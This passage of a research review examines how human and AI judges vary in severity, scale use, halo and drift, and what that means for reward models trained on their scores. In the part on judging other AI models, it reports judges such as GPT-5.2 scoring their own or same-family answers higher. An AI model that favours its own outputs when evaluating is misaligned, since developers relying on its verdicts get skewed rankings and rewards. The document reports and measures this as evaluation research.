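On the Brazilian essays, the harshest judge scored 219 points lower on average than the most lenient judge. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Here are five of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
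| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were at opposite extremes of severity but ordered the essays about equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were equally severe, so a developer who measured only severity would have seen no difference between them, but they had the highest and lowest correlations of all twelve.

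Whether AI judges vary more than people depends on the people. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people is a little unfair, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times what the pair's scores implied. On the other hand, the examiners in Eckes's German writing test spanned 4.26 logits, and the twelve judges spanned 2.72 on the Brazilian essays. (Logits from separate tests are only roughly comparable.)

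A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, about 22% of pairs of judges swapped places in the order from lenient to harsh in English, but only about 6% did in Portuguese. A correction worked out with one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, lowered the typical error only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from errors in the human scores. This correction does help when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, if the human scores are taken as correct. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%.

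A smaller study with older models also found that AI raters of similar severity could differ in how well they agreed with a human rater. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten AI models and two certified human raters score 120 essays by 30 American students of Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differed in overall severity by only 0.16 logits. On one story-writing task, Claude's weighted kappa with the first human rater was 0.71 and Gemini's was 0.27, but on another they were 0.66 and 0.70. Overall severity was a single figure for each model, so it can't explain such a large change between tasks.

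The same human rater had given the models example essays and scoring advice, which may have raised their agreement with that rater. Jiao, Song and Lee warn in the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), that the sample is too small to rank the models.

### Ranking the judges

Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores agree with human scores. Weighted kappa, unlike a correlation, falls when a judge is too harsh, so severity might make a good judge look bad. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa before and after the correction.

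The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal measured only 0.029 on the kappa scale. Shuffling the corrections at random among the judges could produce a reversal of up to 0.107. The preregistered test therefore detected no effect of severity on the ranking.

The test could only detect swaps larger than about 0.11. The five best judges had kappas between 0.336 and 0.367 before the correction, so severity could probably have reordered all five without the test detecting it.

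The result also concerns how judges are ranked rather than how essays are ranked. Even a large effect on the leaderboard would have meant only that developers were choosing the wrong judge. It would not have shown that a judge's severity changes what a model learns from that judge's preferences.

### Compression and halo

The judges seemed harsher on better essays. On the Brazilian essays, they scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Regression to the mean could explain much of what looks like strong scale compression. Some of the essays with the highest human scores happened to get a generous rater, so a second rater will tend to score that group lower even when using the whole scale.

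The English essays allow a better test because each has two human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors don't depend on the grouping. On two of the four sets of essays, all eleven judges still compressed the scale. There was no compression on the third set, and on the fourth, made up of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the differences between good and bad essays.

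If AI judges treat chatbot answers similarly, a reward model trained on their scores would learn gaps that are too small on some kinds of task and too large on others, and no single value of β could correct both. Subtracting an average offset wouldn't help either, because the right amount to subtract would differ between good and bad answers.

Sunkavalli's preregistered test of halo measured how strongly a judge's remaining errors on different criteria were correlated, after allowing for essay quality, severity and the difficulty of each criterion. The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for the trained raters on two sets of English essays. This difference narrowly met the preregistered standard for greater halo in the judges, but a second check overturned the result.

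But the human raters and the AI judges had scored different essays on different criteria. When both scored the same English essays on the same traits, the human raters showed more halo than the AI judges.

| | Median judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures were between 0 and 0.26 in the first analysis. They rose in the second because Sunkavalli fitted one model to the people's and the judges' scores together. A measure that depends so heavily on which other raters are in the data can't show which group has more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Sunkavalli also ran the second check only because a reviewer questioned the first result, and admits that a result in the other direction might not have been questioned.

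A practical remedy, asking for each criterion in a separate request instead of all five at once, worked better and cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges. This could matter for training because correlated errors add up in an essay's total score, while independent errors partly cancel.

### How many reversals come from severity

Sunkavalli broke down the variation in the Brazilian scores by source. These figures can be used to estimate how often two essays on the same prompt are ranked in the wrong order, and how much of that is due to severity. Sunkavalli did not make this estimate. It assumes normal distributions, and "the right order" means the order of the panel's average scores over many repetitions, which may not be the true order.

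| Source of variation | Variance | If one judge scores both essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | This is the difference to detect |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | Cancels |
| Judge by prompt | 245 | Cancels |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | Remains |
| Repetition | 1,877 | Remains |

If one judge scores both essays, the error variance for each is 3,471 + 1,877 = 5,348. If different judges score them, severity and the judge-by-prompt term no longer cancel, and the error variance is 9,641. With angles in radians, the chance of getting the wrong order is

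arctan(√(error variance / essay variance)) / π

| How the two essays are scored | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| By different judges, once each | 22% |
| By the same judge, once each | 18% |
| By the same judge, averaged over many repetitions | 15% |

Using the same judge for both essays prevents only about a fifth of the reversals. Repeating the judgments removes some more. The last 15% come from judge-by-essay variance, the errors a judge makes every time it sees a particular essay.

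Severity matters more in some cases than it does on average. If the harshest judge scored one essay and the most lenient scored the other, about 37% of pairs would come out in the wrong order. Severity also causes a larger share of the reversals when one essay is clearly better. For essays 50 points apart, the chance of a reversal is 36% with different judges and 31% with the same judge. For essays 200 points apart, the chances are 7% and 3% respectively, so severity accounts for more than half of these rarer but more serious mistakes.

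The 18% may be slightly too high. Some of the judge-by-essay variance probably comes from some judges compressing the scale more than others, and compression alone doesn't put two essays in the wrong order.

If the human scores are right, though, the judges do considerably worse. Assuming normal distributions again, correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 mean that a judge and the human scores disagree about the order of 31% to 34% of pairs. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the human scores. The trained raters' scores on the English essays correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77, which implies that the raters disagreed about 22% to 29% of pairs.

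### Judging other AI models

Essays are a convenient test, but developers mostly need judges for the outputs of AI models, where a judge may favour a particular model's answers. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. The same models then scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. This table shows the average scores for two of the five.

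| Judge | Score for GPT-5.2 | Score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 7.96 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 9.06 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 7.91 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.62 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.52 | −0.03 |

Gemini scored both models about 1.7 points higher than Qwen did, but the gap between the models was almost the same for both judges. GPT-5.2 scored itself well above Claude, though neither score was unusually high or low. If the judges differed only in severity, every gap in the last column would be the same, apart from random error.

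Among the five judges' rankings, three different models came first. Qwen tied for first in its own ranking but came last in the panel's overall ranking.

Zhu and colleagues then tested how best to use a limited number of judgments. When one randomly chosen judge scored everything, its top model differed from the whole panel's in 51% of trials. Severity can't explain this, because the same judge scored every model, so the cause must be favouritism or random error. When the five judges took turns, each scoring an equal share of every model's answers, the figure fell to 20%. Taking turns cuts the weight of each judge's favouritism to a fifth, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all five share.

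The favouritism may depend on the kind of task. In a test of simulated mental health support, four of the five judges ranked the models identically. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the detailed clinical criteria left less room for a judge to prefer its own style.

More questions can't cure favouritism, as Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows with 350,000 judgments of AI systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the systems' scores reaches a ceiling:

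system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The system-by-judge variance measures how much judges differ in how they treat particular systems. A judge's severity doesn't appear in the formula because it affects every system equally. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the six current models on that panel. By the same arithmetic as for the essays, a single judge would put 22% of pairs of systems in the wrong order at the lower ceiling and 15% at the higher one, however many questions it scored.

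The six current judges did better on three other sets of questions, with ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93. The system-by-judge variance almost disappeared when the judges compared answers directly, but they then favoured whichever answer came first.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such biases from an MT-Bench leaderboard. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for an answer's position, its length, and whether the model that wrote it came from the same family as the judge. The same-family term was 0.41 logits, which means a judge would prefer its own family's answer to an equally good one 60% of the time. The correction reversed the ranking of about 10% of the pairs of models.

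I would not rely heavily on the corrected ranking. The judge was GPT-4, and we can't tell from one judge's verdicts whether it favours its own family of models or those models are better, so separating the two depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The correction also moved models from the judge's own provider up the ranking, whereas removing favouritism should have moved them down.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

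The reversals so far come from comparing judges with each other or with a single human score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one many-facet Rasch model to human raters' scores and another to AI judges' scores. Eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight models had scored the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

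The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37, even though both fits allowed for severity, so a difference in level can't explain the disagreement. But much of it came from the choice of raters. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven AI judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose to 0.69.

They also measured how far each summary's ratings were from the fitted model's predictions on each of the four qualities, and called a case hard to judge when the gap was large. The hard cases for people differed from those for AI judges, with a rank correlation of just 0.09, and the correlation was the same for the experts and the larger models. The table shows the share of cases above each group's median difficulty.

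| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

A developer who has people check only the summaries that people find hard to judge would therefore miss many of the AI judges' problems, especially with factual consistency. Checking facts against an article may be harder for these models than judging whether a summary reads well.

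The AI judges' errors here aren't random in the usual sense, because Cong and colleagues turned off random sampling. Each judge should give a summary the same score every time, so asking it again wouldn't average its errors away. A large gap between ratings and predictions can also mean that the statistical model fits badly, so "hard to judge" is only a rough label.

### Judging hate speech

Human and AI raters agreed much better about how to rank social media comments by hatefulness. Sachdeva and Boudol took 5,990 comments that people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide, and had nine AI models answer the same questions. They estimated how hateful each comment was, once from the people's answers and once from the models'. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.916. Assuming normal distributions,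 the two sets put roughly one pair of comments in eight in opposite orders.

This result is encouraging for order, but the task was easier than most comparisons in AI training. The comments ranged from supportive remarks to calls for violence, whereas developers often compare two answers of similar quality. Combining nine models also averages out some of their individual errors.

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were less reluctant to flag comments as harmful. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, which brought them closer to the human raters.

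The models also differed on particular questions. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 showed a significant difference beyond the model's overall severity. The models readily applied the general label "hate speech" but less readily said that a comment dehumanized people or called for genocide. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of people and of models said it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. This tendency cancels out when a model compares two comments on one question, but if a developer adds up the answers to all ten questions, it gives some questions more influence on the total than others.

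Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to report harm. The change was significant for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. The shift affects every comment, so it should mostly cancel out if the developer uses the same order throughout. Constructed pairs that mix scores from both orders would have the same problem as pairs that mix harsh and lenient raters.

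Differences in severity by target group are more dangerous, because two comments may be about different groups. Sachdeva and Boudol found significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. After adjusting for each model's overall severity, all nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims and generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. This bias cancels when two comments target the same group, but if one targets Muslims and the other gay people, it can make the less hateful comment look worse, even when a single model judges both.

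The nine models didn't all share the same biases. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to report harm than their overall severity would predict, while the less capable ones were more likely to. A developer who replaced a less capable judge with a more capable one could therefore reverse the order of some pairs, even after correcting both judges for severity.

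## Studies of evaluators over time

Replacing an AI judge changes the evaluator at once, while human raters change gradually and may not notice. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) studies changes from one round of testing to the next, but raters can also drift within a day. Drift over either period can belong to any of the four classes of fault.

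| What changes | Class of fault | Effect when the rater compares two outputs directly | Effect when she scores them at different times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Level shift | None | Can reverse the order |
| Use of the scale | Scale compression | Same winner, perhaps by less | Can reverse the order |
| Consistency | Random error | Weaker preference on average | Weaker preference on average |
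| What the rater rewards | Output-specific bias | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |

Suppose a rater gets steadily harsher during a session, until she is taking half a point off every answer. She gives 4.7 to the first answer, which is worth 4.7, and 4.5 to the last, which is worth 5.0, so the better answer gets the lower score. If she had compared the two directly, the better one would have won by 5.0 to 4.7 at the start of the session or 4.5 to 4.2 at the end.

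The drift reverses the order of a pair only when the better answer comes much later than the worse one. If the answers appear in random order and the rater makes no other errors, this happens to 8% of pairs that are 0.3 points apart and 32% of pairs that are 0.1 points apart. Random order at least keeps the drift from favouring any particular kind of answer. If the rater instead scored all of one model's answers in the first half of the session and all of another's in the second half, the second model would lose an average of 0.25 points relative to the first.

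A change in how a rater uses the scale can do the same kind of damage. If she starts halving each score's distance from 5, she gives an answer worth 8 only 6.5, which is less than the 7 she gave a worse answer that morning.

Direct comparison doesn't correct for a change in what the rater rewards. Suppose answer A deserves 7 for accuracy and 4 for formatting, and answer B deserves 5 and 7. A rater who gives accuracy 70% of the weight prefers A, by 6.1 to 5.6. If she later weights the two equally, she prefers B, by 6.0 to 5.5. If one point equals one logit, she picks A 62% of the time before the change and 38% after it. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from before and after the change would learn no preference between A and B.

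### How to measure drift

A rater's scores may fall late in a contract because the rater has become harsher or because the later outputs are worse. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the sentences from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. The annotator also unknowingly labelled 80 items twice, and 67 kept their label. Of the other 13, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from "annoying" to another label. This is consistent with the annotator becoming harsher, but two changes are far too few to establish it.

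Exam boards use repeats more systematically. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, describes trend scoring, in which raters rescore a sample of responses from an earlier occasion. The responses haven't changed, so any overall change in their scores must come from the raters or the conditions they work under.

With enough overlap, analysts can give each rater a separate severity for each period in the many-facet Rasch model. For a single criterion, the model becomes

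log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity(rater, period) − threshold(k)

If a rater becomes stricter or more lenient between scoring two outputs, the change distorts their comparison just as a difference in strictness between two raters would.

A simpler model has one term for each period, shared by all the raters, so it can miss drift in individual raters. If Ann becomes half a logit harsher while Ben becomes half a logit more lenient, the average doesn't change.

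Dividing the scores into more periods leaves fewer scores for estimating a rater's severity in each one. A Bayesian version of the model addresses this by linking neighbouring periods. It assumes that a rater's severity in one period equals her severity in the last one plus a random change, and it estimates how large those changes usually are for each rater.

Suppose a rater's severity was 0.2 logits on Monday, and her few scores on Tuesday suggest 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6. If her severity usually changes by about 0.3 a day, and we treat Monday's figure as exact, the model gives Tuesday's evidence a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.2, and estimates Tuesday's severity as 0.36. Linking the days this way helps most when only two or three raters score each essay. But it could also hide a sudden change, such as one that follows new instructions, until more scores come in.

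Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, set out to detect several kinds of change in raters with Rasch models. Some are changes in the level of scores, called primacy and recency (a rater with primacy gives progressively harsher scores). Others are changes in the use of the scale, such as growing centrality or extremism. Raters may also become more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue.

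On simulated data, their procedures identified changes in level and scale use well, especially when they were moderate or large. But they detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when those effects were very large. Finding no change is therefore stronger evidence that a rater hasn't become harsher than that she hasn't become careless. None of these categories covers changes in what the rater rewards, which matter most for training on direct comparisons.

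### Human raters in exams

Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, followed 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test, who scored 59,899 examinees over 45 rating sessions from 2009 to 2019. The raters became slightly more lenient with experience, a change that would cancel out in a direct comparison. Raters who skipped sessions were also more likely to be inconsistent. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou link this to losing touch with the community of raters, though people who skip sessions may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

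Drift was also small in a testing programme covering several American states. *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) covers three rounds of testing. To separate changes in the raters from changes in the students, the researchers used responses that experts had already scored. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

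Severity towards a trait lowers both essays' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which essay ranks higher. The order changes only if raters change how much weight they give to differences on each trait. The essay result therefore need not mean that what the raters reward has changed.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that the cumulative drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long. The researchers worked for the company, which scores tests commercially, so they had some interest in finding stability. The figure is also a net effect on students' scores, so individual raters could have drifted much further in directions that offset each other.

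Coetzee and Monteiro (2019), in *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, looked for drift across five administrations of the same version of a 12-station clinical examination. They found progressively harsher scoring in 1 of the 228 cases in which an examiner could have shown it. The drift affected the outcome of one examinee, who was close to the pass mark on all the other stations. A test at the usual 5% level would flag about 11 of 228 cases by chance even if no examiner drifted, so their standard was presumably stricter and may have missed smaller changes.

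Other studies found drift in nearly every case they examined. According to Park's summary of earlier research, Congdon and McQueen followed trained raters on a large-scale assessment for seven days and found differences in severity on every day. Lunz and Stahl found significant instability in two of three grading periods for essays and oral exams. Myford studied ratings of dramatic performances over a month and found significant changes in severity regardless of the raters' expertise.

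These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Congdon and McQueen asked whether severity changed, while Palermo and colleagues asked how much the changes mattered to students. A study with thousands of scores can detect a shift too small to affect many results. The answer also depends on whether researchers follow individuals or groups. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated severities in five successive periods and found that raters drifted towards the group's mean. That means harsh raters softening and lenient ones toughening up, which could leave the group's average where it was. (Some of it may be regression to the mean.)

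The raters' working conditions also differed between studies. Coetzee and Monteiro suggest that access to training may explain why they found less drift than earlier studies. Hoskens and Wilson's raters received feedback through their team leaders while they worked.

Turnover also affects how stable a group of evaluators is. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied from year to year, but the group became more stable when the same people stayed. When newcomers replaced many of them, past data no longer predicted the group's rating behavior well. A developer who hires new contractors for each batch of comparisons faces much the same problem.

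Nearly all this research concerns severity, because exam boards give people absolute scores, but other kinds of drift do occur. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) examined scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. As the scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed significantly, and others changed how they used the categories of the scale.

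In simulations, Park varied how raters drifted and measured how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into the right score categories. Changes in severity had a minimal effect. Changes in discrimination, meaning how well a rater can tell essays of different quality apart, did more harm. This is probably because the model estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it, but can't restore distinctions the rater never made. Direct comparison also corrects for severity but can't restore those distinctions.

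### People who judge AI outputs

Very few published studies follow the same people as they compare AI outputs over weeks or months. The companies that collect the most comparisons rarely release records showing who made each one and when. Existing research is mostly small studies of repeated judgments and of how people write their criteria.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. Only one answer in each pair used stored facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

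| First judgment | Preferred the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Evaluators compared the answers directly in pairs, so a change in severity can't explain the differences. But the differences don't show that anyone's taste changed. Someone with an 80% chance of picking the answer they prefer each time will make the same choice twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so random error alone could produce the overall figure. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The changes would show a drift in what people reward only if they leaned in one direction, such as towards the more personal answers.

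Because of these results, the memory-aware reward model's developers kept only the pairs with a "much better" verdict. This makes the data cleaner but excludes close comparisons, where even a small bias can decide the winner.

Separate scores can also change a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for annotators in PRISM who scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One gave a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" an 87 and a 54. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The analysis selected cases where the scores disagreed, so these examples don't show how often scores change this much. A single pair of scores also can't show whether the annotator had become harsher overall or had changed their mind about that answer.

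*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gives more direct evidence of criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they read outputs. Developers in the study graded outputs while building automatic checks for them. They revised their criteria rapidly, and reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that both subject experts and ordinary users adapted and expanded their criteria after seeing the model's outputs. The paper raises, but does not answer, the question of how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a response to those particular outputs.

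A shift in a rater's standards would be output-specific bias if it changed which answers win, but the later judgments may be the better ones. A rater who discovers in her second week that a chatbot invents references will start to penalize answers she used to like, and it is her early labels that are faulty. Making her stick to her original standards would give the developer more consistent data but a worse reward model. It would be better to have her judge the early pairs again.

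Neither study measured how such changes affect a trained model. The participants in both studies were developing criteria, so they had more freedom to change them than contractors with fixed instructions do.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize a more worrying kind of drift, in which raters who work for a long time with distressing material, or under other sustained strain, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If 20% of the labels came from raters in this state, and that state raised their chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an answer that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen 53% of the time, a gap of 0.12 logits. Training would then raise the odds of the comforting answer by 13% with β at 1, and more than triple them with β at 0.1.

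The numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence from people who rank AI outputs. Their clearest prediction is that raters should prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Only the companies have the records needed to test this. If the hypothesis is right, checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters working under the same conditions would tend to change together.

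### New versions of AI judges

The provider of an AI judge can replace it with a newer model. In the audit of essay judges described earlier, Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. In this table, a negative shift means the newer model is harsher.

| Older and newer model | Shift | Average difference from human scores | Weighted kappa | Correlation with human scores |
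|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

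(Two of the shifts differ from the averages beside them by a point because of rounding.)

All five version changes shifted severity by more than chance could explain. The direction was unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human scores, also clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement.

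Kappa also depends on how severely a judge scores, so the changes in kappa don't prove that the new versions rank the essays differently. Changes in severity alone could explain the whole pattern. Kappa rose in the two cases where the judge moved closer to the human average and fell in the two where it moved further away. Llama went from 30 points above the average to 40 below, about as far away as before, and its kappa hardly changed. Sonnet 4.6 had a much lower kappa than Sonnet 4.5 but a slightly higher correlation with the human scores.

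The correlations don't prove that the order stayed the same, either. Two judges whose scores correlate at 0.51 and 0.53 with the human scores could correlate with each other anywhere between −0.46 and 1. They might make different mistakes equally often. Settling the question would require directly comparing how the old and new versions rank the same essays.

Mixing scores from two versions of an evaluator is risky. If Sonnet 4.5 scored one essay in every pair and Sonnet 4.6 scored the other, the 133-point difference between the versions would by itself put about 29% of pairs in the wrong order, assuming essay quality is normally distributed and varies as much as it did in the audit.

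### Detecting a changed judge

Developers who use a judge through a provider's service may not know when it has changed, because the provider can point the same model name to a new version or change the software that runs it. Sunkavalli therefore tested a monitor that has the old and new versions score the same essays and checks whether the average change in score differs from zero. With 20 essays, it had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift in Opus took about 100 essays. The monitor gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time.

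Twenty essays are enough because the monitor subtracts each essay's old score from its new one, which removes the differences of hundreds of points between good and bad essays. The score changes had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays had a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points. Monitoring kappa was less efficient, catching the 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it couldn't show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

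When an AI product's scores fall, its developer also has to work out whether the product or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing in a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge keeps rescoring. Changes in the product can't affect these items' scores, so if those scores change, the judge has changed. In tests where the judge was actually switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

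Li also tested the common practice of repeating a significance test every time a new score arrives. This gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li's method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often the developer checks. But if the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method reports only the judge's change, so the developer has to fix the judge before looking for a change in the product.

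Both monitors track average scores, so they can miss the changes that matter most for training on comparisons. If a new version adds 50 points to long essays and takes 50 off short ones, the average stays the same on a test set with equal numbers of each, but a short essay that was 80 points better than a long one now scores 20 points lower. To catch this, a developer could count how many pairs of test essays change order between the old and new versions, and compare that with how many change between two runs of the old version. Twenty essays on the same prompt make 190 pairs, so the scores already collected for the severity monitor would be enough for a rough check.

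## Experiments on scoring and comparing

A direct comparison cancels an evaluator's severity, but it may also change what she pays attention to. If seeing two outputs together makes her care more about one quality and less about another, her ranking can differ from the one her separate scores would give, for better or worse. Psychologists have studied this for decades, using lawsuits, second-hand books and job applicants. Researchers have recently run similar tests on AI judges.

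### Agreeing on outrage but not on dollars

American juries can award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) analyses an experiment in which 899 adults eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured someone. Each person judged ten of the 28 cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on seven-point scales. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars.

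The groups put the cases in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between average punishment ratings and median awards. But individual awards varied greatly. This table shows how much of the variance in people's answers came from differences between the cases, first for the raw answers and then after converting each person's answers to a ranking.

| Question | Raw answers | Rankings |
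|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

Nobody had told the participants how many dollars a typical case was worth, so each had to choose a scale. One juror might award $1 million and $2 million in two cases where another awards $10 million and $20 million. The second juror's awards are higher (a difference in level) and ten times as far apart (a difference in stretch). Ranking each juror's awards removes both differences.

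Taking the logarithm of every award raised the share from 6% to 42%. On a logarithmic scale, the second juror's two awards are no further apart than the first juror's, but they are still higher. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from removing the stretch, with a smaller gain from removing the remaining differences in level. (The division is rough, because each conversion also changes the total variance.)

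About half the variance in the rankings still came from random error and real disagreement about which companies had behaved worse, rather than from the cases. Comparing the cases directly wouldn't remove that disagreement.

Dollar awards were still unreliable when the researchers averaged them over simulated juries of twelve, with an estimated reliability of only 0.42. Discussion may make the dollar scale even less stable. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people judged cases alone and then in groups of six. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median group award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest any member had favoured beforehand.

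On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, discussion stretched the ratings instead of compressing them. Groups rated mild cases lower than their median member had, and serious cases higher. Evaluators who talked before scoring chatbot answers might likewise exaggerate the differences between the answers while keeping them in the same order.

The jurors in the original experiment judged each case separately, and the researchers ranked the awards afterwards. The rankings were therefore what this report calls constructed pairs from a single rater. The results show the benefit of removing each rater's personal scale, but not that people would order the cases the same way if they compared them directly.

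### Comparing employees and schoolwork

Other research suggests that comparison can make judgments more accurate as well as more consistent. In a 2011 review, the psychologists Richard Goffin and James Olson argued that relative ratings, such as an employee's standing among colleagues, tend to predict outside measures better than absolute ratings do. Outside measures matter because raters who share a bias can agree perfectly and still be wrong. But relative ratings still use a scale, so this evidence supports giving raters something to compare with but doesn't show that they should only pick winners.

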